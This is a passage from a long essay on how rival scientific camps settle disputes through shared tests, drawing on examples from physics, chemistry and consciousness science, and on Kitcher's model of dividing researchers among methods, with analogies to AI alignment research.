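The second, much less dramatic test involves density functional theory, which chemists and materials scientists use to calculate the properties of solids. The theory works with the overall density of the electrons instead of a full description of how they all move together. Nobody knows the exact form of one term in the theory, so users choose an approximation for it, along with a program to run the calculation. Some programs treat every electron explicitly, and others replace the inner electrons of each atom with a smooth "pseudopotential" to save computing time. By the 2010s there were so many programs that a reader couldn't easily tell whether two published results differed because of the physics or the software.

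Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues (2016), in *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids*, compared 15 programs with 40 types of potentials or basis sets (the functions from which a program builds its electron orbitals). Everybody used the same approximation for the unknown term, known as PBE. For 71 crystals, each of a single element, they calculated how the energy changes as the crystal is squeezed or stretched. They then scored any two programs, a and b, by the typical gap between their curves:

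$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V_2-V_1}\int_{V_1}^{V_2}\left[E_a(V)-E_b(V)\right]^2 dV}$$

The volume V₁ is 6 per cent below the crystal's natural volume, and V₂ is 6 per cent above it. *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (2016) reports that recent programs and pseudopotentials differ from one another by about as much as high-precision experiments do. Older methods agreed less well.

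Largely the same people set and took this test. They were comparing programs with one another, so they had no correct answer to hide, and they hid nothing else. In principle, a developer could have tuned a program to agree with the majority. Nobody formally penalized the older methods, but their users now had figures showing how far off those methods were, and developers had a standard way to document improvements.

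The programs agreed on what PBE predicts, but PBE slightly overestimates the size of many crystals, and 15 programs that solve its equations perfectly will all make the same mistake. The comparison allows a materials scientist to stop worrying about which good program a colleague used. Finding out whether PBE is accurate enough for the job still requires laboratory measurements.

### Predicting crystals before anyone has seen them

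Crystal structure predictions can be tested in a laboratory. The task is to predict how molecules will pack together in a solid from only a flat diagram of one molecule. Drug companies care because many compounds can pack in several ways, and a different packing may dissolve differently in the body. In 1998 the makers of the HIV drug ritonavir had to withdraw its capsules after a less soluble form unexpectedly appeared.

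Since 1999 the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), which maintains the main database of molecular crystal structures, has run blind tests of crystal structure prediction. CCDC's *CSP Blind Tests* gives the rules. The organisers choose crystals whose structures experimenters have determined but not published. Participants get a diagram of the molecule and some information about any solvent in the crystal, and have a year to submit predictions. The organisers then reveal the structures, score the predictions, and hold a meeting where everyone discusses what went wrong.

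*The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* (Hunnisett, Nyman and colleagues, 2024) describes very different methods. Some programs place molecules on a regular grid, some place them at random, some assemble crystals from likely pairs and chains, and some use genetic algorithms to derive new structures from the best ones so far. Participants don't have to explain why their approach should work.

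In the early tests, each group could submit three guesses per molecule. In 2001 several groups correctly predicted the structures of small rigid molecules, but none succeeded with a larger one that had a freely rotating part. After the third test, Bouke van Eijck compared the groups' full lists of candidates for two molecules and found that most structures on one group's list were missing from the others. Hunnisett and colleagues call this worrying, though a pluralist might be pleased to see different methods finding different things. A thorough search should find all the plausible structures whatever method it uses, and most of these searches had evidently missed many.

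By the sixth test, the rules had changed to let groups submit ranked lists of up to 100 structures (Reilly, Cooper and colleagues, 2016, *Report on the sixth blind test of organic crystal structure prediction methods*). These lists showed whether a group had found the right structure but ranked it too low. Together, the 25 submissions included every target except one form of a drug candidate.

The seventh test, the latest to have published results, had seven targets and ran from October 2020 to June 2022. This time the organisers tested generating structures and ranking them in separate phases. *Genarris 3.0* reports that for the ranking phase the CCDC gave all participants lists of structures to rank. In the first phase, many groups found the known forms of a small, flexible farm chemical, but few succeeded with the more complicated targets. In the second, the established methods, based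 on density functional theory, mostly agreed with experiment to within their expected error. A much faster machine-learning method also did well in many cases. For one target, the density-functional methods all predicted a packing more stable than any that chemists had yet made, so the known experimental structures may not include the most stable one.

Researchers can keep using a method that does badly in these tests, but they see the scores, and many eventually switch. Grid-based searches were common in the first tests and have now largely disappeared. The failures are also public, because the CCDC released a database of 171,679 predicted structures after the seventh test, as announced in its *Overcoming Pharmaceutical and Other Materials Issues Before They Exist*. The organisers also keep making the test harder. CCDC's *Conclusions of the 7th Crystal Structure Prediction Blind Test* names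 disorder, where molecules in a crystal don't all line up the same way, as a problem that earlier tests had avoided and industry now needs to solve.

### Trading zones

Tests like these need people from different traditions to work together, sometimes for years. Peter Galison's history of particle physics, *Image and Logic* (1997), examines how theorists, experimenters and instrument builders do this despite their different training and different ideas of a convincing argument. Kuhn had suggested that groups with different paradigms partly talk past each other. Galison drew on anthropologists' accounts of peoples who traded successfully while disagreeing completely about what the goods meant. The traders needed only local rules of exchange and a simplified common language, or pidgin. Galison called the places where scientists cooperate in this way "trading zones".

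Galison's best-known example is the wartime laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where physicists and radio engineers developed radar. The physicist Julian Schwinger could fully describe the electromagnetic fields inside a metal waveguide, but the engineers thought in terms of circuits and didn't need most of that detail. Schwinger learned to convert his results into an equivalent circuit that showed the engineers only the inputs and outputs. Galison argues that this habit influenced Schwinger's later work in quantum theory, which included the first calculation of the electron's magnetic anomaly.

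The muon dispute has produced a small trading zone of its own. *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (Boccaletti, Borsanyi and colleagues, 2024) describes a collaboration between the lattice theorists of BMW and three specialists in collider data who also worked on the new BaBar measurement. Both methods can produce the same intermediate quantity, a function of time, so the collaborators used the lattice for short and medium times and collider data for the longest times, where lattice calculations are noisy and the collider experiments agree with one another. They had to decide only what each method would supply, not which was better overall. *Utility of a hybrid approach to the hadronic vacuum polarisation contribution* (Davies, Kronfeld and colleagues, 2024) points out that the total shouldn't depend on where the switch between methods falls, so moving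 it is a further check on both.

John Dewey had a similar idea in 1938, when he described the unity of science as a problem of coordinating many fields to attack practical problems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But a trading zone only makes cooperation possible. Schwinger and the engineers could also test their work by checking whether the radar set detected aircraft. Without a test like that, two groups could exchange ideas for years while both were wrong.

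### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher Helen Longino developed her account mainly in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). She argues that scientists need background assumptions to connect an observation with a hypothesis, and that people who share an assumption tend not to notice it. Her remedy is criticism from people who don't share it. She thinks a community's results deserve to count as knowledge only if this criticism is effective, which requires four things.

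The community must have public forums where criticism gets roughly the same weight as original research. There must be uptake, meaning that people sometimes change their views in response to criticism rather than merely tolerating it. The community must also have public standards that critics can appeal to and can themselves criticize. Everyone must have equal intellectual authority, except that people may earn more by knowing more about a subject. Being powerful or well connected must not give anyone more.

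The questioning of CMD-3 meets some of these conditions well. The seminars provided a forum, and the panel's questions covered the whole analysis. The Theory Initiative arranged them specially for a result that disagreed with earlier ones, so CMD-3 may have faced closer scrutiny than its rivals had. But there was a lot of uptake. When the result survived, the group stopped offering a collider-based value, although its 2020 prediction had depended on one.

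Longino's conditions are harder to apply where people disagree about who is qualified. Someone must decide which critics know enough to deserve an answer, and a close-knit community may sincerely conclude that outsiders don't. A community could also meet all four conditions and remain divided if its members criticise one another fairly but have no observation that bears on the dispute. The CMD-3 seminars found no mistake, and the disagreement with KLOE was just as large afterwards.

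### What to look for in a shared test

The three cases suggest some questions to ask about a proposed test in any field.

1. Do the rivals answer the same question? Lattice and collider methods both give a number for one contribution to one quantity. If each side predicts something different, both can succeed without learning anything about each other.
2. Did they accept the test before they saw the result? Groups that enter a crystal test know how the organisers will score them. Someone who hears the score first can usually find a reason why the test was unfair.
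3. Does the right answer come from outside the methods under test? X-ray measurements of a crystal owe nothing to anyone's prediction program. The density-functional comparison had no such outside answer.
4. Who knows the answer while the work is going on? Ideally it is somebody with no stake in the result, like the people who set Fermilab's clock. Where the answer is already public, analysts can at least hide their own numbers from themselves.
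5. Is the test precise enough to tell the rivals apart? The two hadronic values differ by about 200 units and the measured anomaly is uncertain by less than 15. With an uncertainty of 300, both sides could have claimed success.
6. Can a loser find out what went wrong? The crystal organisers learned to separate finding a structure from ranking it. A single total, like the muon's anomaly, can also come out right because two errors cancel.
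7. Are the test cases like the ones people care about? Success with small rigid molecules said little about drugs, which is why the targets have become larger and more flexible.
8. Will there be another round? Repetition gives losers a reason to improve their methods and makes a lucky win less important.

A useful test can lack some of these features. The density-functional comparison had no outside answer to check against and kept nothing secret, but it still identified the programs whose results disagreed with the others, because all the developers had agreed on the equations to solve. Rivals who don't share equations depend much more on an outside answer, and on someone both sides trust to hold it.

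## What happens in science when rivals share no test?

Some scientific disputes lack an agreed test like the ones for muons and crystals. Physicists have argued for a century about what quantum mechanics means, and for about forty years about how to combine it with gravity. Researchers take more than twenty theories of consciousness seriously, and rival theorists only recently agreed to an experiment that either side could lose. These fields may resemble alignment more than nuclear physics does. Some rivals in them disagree amicably, while others make accusations of pseudoscience.

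### One calculation, many interpretations

Quantum mechanics describes a particle with a wavefunction. For an electron whose spin may turn out to be up or down, it has the form

$$\psi = a\,|\text{up}\rangle + b\,|\text{down}\rangle$$

A detector registers "up" with probability |a|² and "down" with probability |b|². Physicists agree on this rule, but not on what happens to the "down" part when the detector registers "up". The main answers are:

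| Interpretation | What happens in a measurement | Favoured by | New predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | The electron acquires a definite spin only when someone measures it | 36% | No |
| Epistemic | The observer's information changes | 17% | No |
| Many worlds | Both results occur, in separate branches of the universe | 15% | No |
| Bohmian | The result follows from a position that the electron had all along | 7% | No |
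| Spontaneous collapse | The wavefunction collapses by itself, with or without an observer | 4% | Yes |

The percentages come from a 2025 survey by the journal Nature, reported in *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, which Scientific American reprinted. Nature e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published on quantum mechanics, and also invited people at a centenary meeting on the island of Heligoland. Just over 1,100 replied. They were also divided over the wavefunction, which 36 per cent considered real, 47 per cent a useful tool, and 8 per cent a description of somebody's beliefs. They split evenly, 45 per cent to 45 per cent, on whether there is a boundary between the quantum and classical worlds.

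Nature's survey had a response rate of around 7 per cent, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the disagreement is clearly real. It also doesn't seem to be fading. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) reports an earlier, much smaller poll in which 42 per cent chose Copenhagen and 18 per cent many worlds. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks down Nature's results by career stage and finds a variety of views in every generation, so younger physicists don't appear to be settling the matter.

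The disagreement does little harm to daily work because everyone calculates |a|² in the same way. Bohmians assume that electrons' starting positions are distributed so that "up" occurs with this frequency. Supporters of many worlds say that the detector and electron enter a combined state with two branches, and that the observer in each branch sees one result. Critics doubt that many worlds can explain why some results are more likely than others, but its supporters still use the standard probabilities. Someone building a quantum computer can ignore the argument. Carlo Rovelli, who has his own interpretation, told Nature that Copenhagen would be enough for him if he only used quantum mechanics in a laboratory.

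Most of the physicists who responded also did not accept their favourite interpretation in the sense of believing it. Only 24 per cent thought it was correct, while the others considered it adequate or useful in some circumstances.

Treating the question as closed has done more harm than leaving it open. After the Second World War, most physicists came to regard it as a distraction. In 1964 John Bell showed that if particles have definite properties before measurement, and only their immediate surroundings can affect them, then correlations between measurements on separated pairs can't exceed a certain limit. Quantum mechanics predicts that they can. John Clauser ran the first test in 1972, and his results exceeded the limit, but he struggled to get a permanent academic job, partly because many colleagues didn't consider the subject real physics. He shared the 2022 Nobel Prize with Alain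 Aspect and Anton Zeilinger. At Heligoland, Aspect disagreed with Zeilinger's claim that there is no quantum world.

### Interpretations that can lose

Spontaneous-collapse theories change the basic equation, so experiments can test them. In the original version, from 1986, each proton or neutron has a chance λ of about 10⁻¹⁶ per second of collapsing by itself. For an object with N of them, the rate is

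$$\Gamma = N\lambda$$

A lone proton would take about 300 million years to collapse. A speck of dust containing 10¹⁸ protons and neutrons would collapse in about a hundredth of a second, which would explain why nobody sees dust in two places at once.

In 2025 physicists in Vienna reported wave-like interference from clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms. At the original rate, a cluster of that size would collapse about once in two thousand years, so the experiment couldn't detect the effect. But collapses should also jolt charged particles and make them give off faint X-rays. In 2021 physicists using a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy saw fewer X-rays than the simplest theory in which gravity causes collapse had predicted. Data from XENONnT, a dark-matter experiment, have ruled out several more versions, according to Particle.news' *Nature Survey Reveals Deep Divisions Over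 Quantum Mechanics Interpretations*. No experiment has yet found evidence for the modified equation, as Gibney (2025) notes in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, but versions with a low enough collapse rate have not been ruled out.

Some experimenters also want to test Bohmian mechanics. In 2025 one group argued that the speed at which particles tunnel through a barrier contradicts it. But the standard form of Bohmian mechanics gives the same statistics as ordinary quantum mechanics, so a measurement that agrees with ordinary quantum mechanics can hardly refute it. Still, 58 per cent of the respondents to Nature's survey expected experiments to help decide between interpretations, and Bell's work is a good reason not to dismiss that expectation.

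### Strings, loops and jobs

Three-quarters of the respondents also expected a more complete theory to replace quantum mechanics eventually. One reason is that it doesn't describe gravity. Physicists expect the effects of quantum gravity to become strong at about the Planck energy,

$$E_P=\sqrt{\frac{\hbar c^5}{G}}\approx 1.2\times10^{19}\ \text{GeV}$$

where ħ sets the scale of quantum effects, c is the speed of light and G is the strength of gravity. The Large Hadron Collider reaches 13,600 GeV, which is too low by a factor of roughly 10¹⁵.

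String theorists replace point particles with tiny vibrating strings. One kind of vibration behaves like the particle that would carry gravity, and they hope that others correspond to the known particles, so that a single theory would cover every force. The theory needs extra dimensions of space, and there are so many ways to curl these up that theorists can't say which particles it predicts. Researchers in loop quantum gravity are less ambitious. They apply quantum rules to space itself and leave the other forces alone. In their theory, areas come in steps:

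$$A = 8\pi\gamma\,\ell_P^2\sum_i\sqrt{j_i(j_i+1)}$$

Here ℓ_P is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, each j is a whole or half number, and γ is a constant that the theory doesn't fix. The theory's proponents have not yet shown convincingly that smooth, ordinary space emerges on large scales.

String theorists and loop theorists have both tried to derive Stephen Hawking's result that a black hole's entropy is a quarter of its surface area, in suitable units. In 1996 string theorists got the quarter exactly, but for an idealized type of black hole unlike any astronomers observe. Loop theorists can treat more realistic black holes, but they usually get the quarter by choosing the parameter γ to fit. Nobody has measured a black hole's entropy, so each side can reasonably prefer its own result.

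The physicist Lee Smolin, who has worked on both string theory and a rival to it, complained in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006) that string theory was crowding out other approaches to quantum gravity. He wrote that in fifteen years American research universities had appointed only three assistant professors who worked on those other approaches, all in one research group. He thought that no programme should dominate a field's institutions before it has convincing experimental support. Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, replied that physicists had chosen string theory because it kept producing good ideas. It has given mathematicians and other physicists useful tools. But if departments hire for only one approach, a young physicist who prefers another can't keep working on it for long.

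### Can a theory earn trust without experiments?

In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher Richard Dawid argued that physicists can have good reasons to trust string theory before testing it. They have searched hard for another unified theory of all the forces and found none. The theory has explained things it was not designed to explain. Earlier theories that physicists trusted on similar grounds also held up when tested, as when experimenters found the Higgs particle in 2012, almost half a century after theorists proposed it.

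Dawid and two colleagues later put the argument from missing alternatives in terms of probability. Suppose, for illustration, that either one theory could do the job or ten equally good ones could, and that both possibilities are equally likely. The theory in hand then has a 55 per cent chance of being right. Now suppose physicists search for others and find none. A thorough search, with only a 20 per cent chance of missing all nine others if they existed, raises the theory's chance of being right to 85 per cent. A poor search, with a 90 per cent chance of missing them, raises it only to 57 per cent.

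If Smolin is right that hardly anyone can make a living by looking for alternatives, the failure to find them gives Dawid only weak evidence. The record of earlier theories is also less encouraging than the Higgs example suggests. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find supersymmetric particles, partly because they found the theory elegant, but it has found none.

The cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk argued in Nature in December 2014 that loosening the demand for testability would damage science and public trust in it. They proposed asking theorists what evidence would persuade them to abandon a theory, and said that if they had no answer, the theory wasn't scientific. Dawid wasn't proposing to abandon experiments, though, and a year later he, Ellis and Silk took part in a workshop on the question in Munich. Rovelli, a founder of loop quantum gravity, made what seems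 the best reply to Dawid. He said scientists have always used arguments like Dawid's to decide what to work on, but calling them "confirmation" suggests a reliability that only tests can provide. In Laudan's terms, Dawid's arguments support pursuing string theory much better than they support accepting it.

Neither loop theorists nor string theorists can easily answer Ellis and Silk's question. Some physicists had suggested that if space is grainy, high-energy light would travel at a slightly different speed from low-energy light. In 2009 astronomers timed gamma rays from a distant explosion and found no such effect at the strength the simplest models implied. Most loop theorists answered that their theory doesn't require the effect. String theorists can likewise say that their theory doesn't require supersymmetric particles light enough for today's colliders to produce.

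In March 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy is weakening over time. The statistical significance ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova data the team included. Weakening dark energy would fit the view of some string theorists, who had conjectured that their theory forbids constant dark energy, but other string theorists think the theory allows it. Confirming the result therefore wouldn't decide between string theory and loop quantum gravity.

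Other physicists hope to find out whether gravity can entangle two small masses, meaning link their quantum states. String theory and loop quantum gravity both imply that it can. Jonathan Oppenheim, whose theory leaves gravity unquantized, has a bet at odds of 5,000 to 1 against the loop theorist Rovelli and the string theorist Geoff Penington, who are on the same side of the bet even though they belong to rival camps.

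### A test of consciousness that both sides signed

Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, examined more than 400 experiments on consciousness and found that he could largely predict which theory an experiment would support from its design alone (Quanta Magazine, *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved*, 2023). In 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation brought rival theorists to Seattle to plan an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views design a study together and state their predictions beforehand.

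The organisers settled on two theories. Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts from features that all experience seems to share, such as being unified. It equates consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, and its supporters expect to find most of this ability in the densely connected sensory areas at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues, people become conscious of something when their brains broadcast it widely enough to use in decisions and learning. Its supporters expect a burst of activity, called ignition, in a network that includes the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain.

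The theorists and a group of neutral researchers agreed on the predictions, the analysis and what would count as failure. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), including Tononi and Dehaene, published the plan. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Neutral teams showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. Participants pressed a button when they saw certain targets, such as one particular face. In every block, half the images belonged to categories irrelevant to the task, which let the researchers separate seeing an image from responding to it.

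The teams scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. For the two scanning methods, the researchers tuned their analysis on a third of the data and then ran it on the rest. The main results were:

| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace prediction | Result |
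|---|---|---|---|
| Where can a decoder read what the person sees? | Best at the back, with nothing gained by adding the front | At the front as well | Category at both; orientation reliably only at the back; adding the front didn't help |
| How long does the activity last? | At the back, as long as the image | At the front, one burst when the image appears and another when it vanishes | Some lasting activity at the back; only the first burst at the front |
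| Which areas work together? | Areas at the back, in lasting synchrony | Areas at the back and front, briefly | Neither, on the measure agreed beforehand |

A decoder using the electrode recordings could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy at the back of the brain and about 70 per cent at the front. At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the image. None of the 655 at the front showed the pair of bursts that Dehaene's theory predicts, though a later exploratory analysis found one electrode with a similar pattern at the wrong time. A second measure of how brain areas work together, which wasn't in the original plan, showed brief links between front and back, as Dehaene had predicted, and no lasting ones within the back.

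Ferrante and colleagues regard the missing synchrony as the most direct challenge to IIT. For the workspace theory, they single out the missing second burst and the failure to find details such as orientation reliably at the front of the brain. They decline to name a winner and invite readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

### How the theorists took it

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who coined the term "adversarial collaboration", had warned the project's leaders that adversaries don't change their minds. He told them that when adversaries face an awkward result, "their IQ leaps 15 points". When the team presented the results in New York in June 2023, Dehaene joked that he had decided to follow Kahneman's advice.

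Tononi's side said the results supported their central claim, that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. They attributed the missing synchrony to poor coverage, since only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 at the front. The point about the electrodes is fair, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge it, but the magnetic recordings covered the whole brain and didn't show lasting synchrony either.

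Dehaene stressed that the first burst had appeared even for images that didn't matter to the task. He thought the second was missing because participants had stopped attending to the image before it vanished. The published plan did make the second burst conditional, predicting it "if this offset is consciously detected". Ferrante and colleagues find Dehaene's explanation hard to accept, because a blank screen replacing a face is an obvious change in what a person experiences. In the lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) concedes that the prediction of a second burst failed but says that it wasn't a core prediction of his theory.

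To his credit, Dehaene helped to test his explanation. He, Lucia Melloni, one of the project's neutral leaders, and two others had people respond to sounds while looking at the same kinds of images. People respond more slowly to one thing when their minds are busy with another, so responses should be delayed while an image occupies the workspace. Images slowed the responses when they appeared near the time of a sound, even if they weren't targets, but had very little effect when they disappeared. Dehaene concludes that people are conscious of such an image only briefly. The preprint *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period* points out that earlier studies hadn't measured the timing of conscious access directly.

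A supporter of IIT could accept all these measurements and reply that people still see an image after it has stopped interfering with other tasks. The original experiment assumed that participants were conscious of each image for as long as it was on the screen, and Dehaene now rejects that assumption. The collaboration had many features of a good shared test, but the researchers had no measurement that could show when a participant was conscious as clearly as an X-ray can show the structure of a crystal.

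The experiment's other weakness was that it tested claims about where and when brain activity occurs, not the central ideas of either theory. Nobody measured phi, the quantity that defines consciousness in IIT. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could respond to failed predictions by changing the claims about the brain and keeping the central idea. Other theories also make some of the same predictions, and Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) argue in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that such a test counts against a class of predictions and can't decide between theories that share those predictions.

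The collaboration planned a second experiment, which compares images that people notice with images they miss while playing a video game. Dehaene had preferred this design from the start. The results had not been published as of February 2026. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests in monkeys and mice, again with Tononi as a co-author.

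### The pseudoscience letter

The worst quarrel began outside the collaboration. At the New York event, the organisers displayed the results as a red and green scorecard, on which IIT had slightly more green, and press coverage followed. In September 2023, 124 researchers posted an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience, as Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reported. They said that the experiment hadn't tested the theory's core, and objected that the theory might imply that even plants are slightly conscious. They also worried that public belief in the theory could affect abortion, the regulation of AI and the treatment of coma patients.

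Hakwan Lau, one of the people behind the letter, had helped to develop a competing theory. He had attended the Seattle meeting, but the group left higher-order theories, which he favours, for another collaboration because it couldn't find predictions that would separate them from Dehaene's. He later reviewed the paper by the collaboration, named the Cogitate Consortium, for Nature, and posted his negative review online a month before the letter appeared. It isn't ideal for a competitor to review a paper and then lead a public campaign, though his criticisms may be right regardless of his own theory, and many of the other signatories had no part in the contest.

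The philosopher David Chalmers, who had taken part in the project, compared the label to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute" (ScienceAlert, 2023). He thought that IIT had many problems but that the letter would harm the whole field. A former research fellow of Christof Koch, one of IIT's leading supporters, argued for criticising the theory on scientific and philosophical grounds rather than political ones in *In defense of scientifically and philosophically (not politically) critiquing neurobiological theories* (Blog of the APA, 2023).

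The critics then set out a fuller argument in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (IIT Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025), saying that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. According to The New York Times (2025), Tononi and his colleagues answered that the letter "had much fervor and little fact" and that the new paper was an attempt at damage control.

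The critics' point about the core is serious, and Dehaene makes a version of it himself, but the label was a poor way to express it. Supporters of IIT had publicly committed to predictions that could fail, and one did. The letter gave other theorists little reason to take the same risk.

### Why some rivals got along

Physicists easily tolerate rival interpretations of quantum mechanics because they share every calculation that matters for their work and few jobs depend on the answer. Someone who builds lasers for a living can believe in many worlds. A string theorist can't switch to loop quantum gravity as easily, because each theory takes years to learn and departments hire specialists. Every appointment therefore strengthens one side a little, even though both accept the same established physics. Clauser's career suggests that hiring can cause trouble even where the predictions are identical,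 if the people doing the hiring don't think a question is worth asking.

Practical consequences also mattered. Choosing the wrong interpretation of quantum mechanics harms nobody, but a wrong theory of consciousness could affect how doctors treat patients who can't respond. High stakes justify strong criticism of a theory, but they also make people want to stop colleagues from pursuing it, even though the danger comes from doctors or governments relying on it too soon.

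Stating in advance what would count as losing helped less than one might hope. In 1998 Koch bet Chalmers that scientists would find the neural basis of consciousness within 25 years. He conceded the bet on stage in New York, but neither he nor Dehaene gave up his theory. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told The New York Times that the best one can hope for is that other people change their minds. Still, the theorists who had agreed to the test kept working with their rivals afterwards, and Dehaene's failed prediction led to a new experiment.

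Alignment looks more like consciousness science than quantum mechanics in these respects. Its camps don't share a set of calculations, they compete for staff and money, and their mistakes could be very harmful. If they agree to a test, they should settle beforehand what counts as losing and what the loser will give up. Tononi and Dehaene could each have a prediction about the brain fail and still keep the theory behind it. An AI company deciding whether to rely on a method would need to know whether a failed test rules the method out or only means that the test needs a different probe or a better judge.

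## When does backing several approaches beat backing the best one?

Tononi and Dehaene both kept their theories after the experiment, and that may have been good for the study of consciousness. A field can gain when some people work on an idea that most of its members think is probably wrong. Philosophers have built mathematical models to study when this gain occurs and when it disappears.

### Dividing the researchers

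The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that the phlogiston theory had a probability of 0.51 until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier lowered it to 0.49. If every chemist had worked on the more probable theory, they would all have switched theories that afternoon. Each would have acted reasonably, but anyone in charge of chemistry would have wanted some of them to be slower to switch. Kitcher also gives a real case, continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the idea, which turned out to be right.

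Kitcher's model concerns chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can make guesses and build models out of rods and balls. If n chemists use method i, its chance of success is

$$P_i(n)=p_i\,(1-e^{-kn})$$

Here p_i is the chance that the method would work with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Each extra person helps less than the one before.

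Suppose there are 20 chemists, p is 0.5 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building, and k is 0.1. Assume for now, as Kitcher does, that at most one method can work, so their chances of success can be added.

| Crystallographers | Model-builders | Crystallography succeeds | Model-building succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 43.2% | 0% | 43.2% |
| 16 | 4 | 39.9% | 9.9% | 49.8% |
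| 13 | 7 | 36.4% | 15.1% | 51.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 31.6% | 19.0% | 50.6% |
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 25.9% | 25.9% |

Everyone agrees that crystallography is the better method, and yet the community does best with seven people doing something else. The twentieth crystallographer adds only 0.7 percentage points to the chance of success, whereas the first model-builder adds 2.9. In general, the best number of crystallographers out of N chemists is

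$$n=\frac{N}{2}+\frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2k}$$

which is about 12.6 here. If the formula gives more than N, everyone should use the favourite. That happens when the workforce is small, when extra people help only slowly, or when one method is far more promising than the other. With the same methods but only five chemists, all five should do crystallography. So the model supports Rohin Shah's remark that a field with five researchers shouldn't spread out, and it supports him again when he says that a field with a million should.

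The result depends on several assumptions. If both methods can work, and their successes are independent, the best split is 14 to 6 and the chance of success is 46.1 per cent. This is still higher than 43.2 per cent, but the gain falls from eight percentage points to three because some of the model-builders' successes come when the crystallographers would have succeeded anyway.

The shape of the curve matters more. Some projects achieve almost nothing until they have enough people, and Kitcher also considers a return function that rises slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off. Suppose that each method needs all 20 chemists to reach its full potential. Then putting everyone on crystallography gives a 50 per cent chance of success, and dividing them equally gives 40 per cent. If eight people are enough for each method, dividing them gives 80 per cent. Anyone who wants to spread alignment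 researchers across more agendas therefore needs to know roughly how many people an agenda requires before it makes progress. Nobody seems to know this for the theory of agency, where some problems have fewer than ten people working on them.

Kitcher's chemists can also recognise the right structure when they find it, and this assumption is the hardest to carry over to alignment. He relies on something similar when he extends the model from methods to theories. Suppose two theories have probabilities q₁ and q₂, which add up to 1. If everyone works on the favourite, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community divides its effort, it gains a smaller amount u₂ when the true theory overcomes its problems and the false one doesn't. Let p be the chance that a true theory, with enough people working on it, overcomes its problems. Dividing the effort is better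 if

$$p\,u_2>(q_1-q_2)\,u_1$$

If p = 0.5 and u₂ is 80 per cent of u₁, the community should divide its effort unless the favourite is more than 70 per cent likely to be true.

Kitcher assumes here that any theory which overcomes all its problems is true, and he calls this very optimistic. It would be much too optimistic for alignment, because a method might deal with every failure that researchers can produce in today's models and then fail in a more capable one. Such a false success could be worse than no success, since a developer might rely on it. In that case, working on more approaches creates more chances to be fooled as well as more chances to be right.

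### Credit as an incentive

Scientists choose their own projects, so Kitcher asks whether they would divide themselves sensibly. Chemists who all pick the method most likely to work will choose crystallography. Wanting a prize may lead some to choose differently, because the more people use a method, the smaller each one's chance of the prize if it works. In the example above, suppose that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get the prize. With 20 crystallographers, each has a 2.2 per cent chance of winning, but one who switched to model-building would have a 2.9 per cent chance. People keep switching until there are 16 crystallographers and 4 model-builders, when nobody can do better by moving. The community's chance of success is then 49.8 per cent, so chemists who care only about the prize still achieve most of the possible improvement over all 20 choosing crystallography.

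This can fail when a project needs a critical mass of researchers. If each method needs eight people, a lone model-builder has a 1.3 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 2.5 per cent for each of 20 crystallographers, so nobody switches to model-building. Three people who switched together would each have a 3.2 per cent chance. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can take their students with them when they switch methods may make a science more flexible.

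Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that science already has a suitable incentive. Under the priority rule, scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, no matter how close the others were or how hard they worked. He argues that the rule, though it looks unfair, rewards people for joining projects where they add most to the chance of a discovery. He thinks it works especially well where a second success brings society little extra benefit, as when two teams find the structure of the same molecule.

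In safety research, by contrast, a second success is often still useful. A second, independent method for detecting deception could be extremely valuable even if another team has already published one. Carefully repeating the original result could be too, but *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication. A field that gave credit only for being first would tend to produce many methods but recheck few of them.

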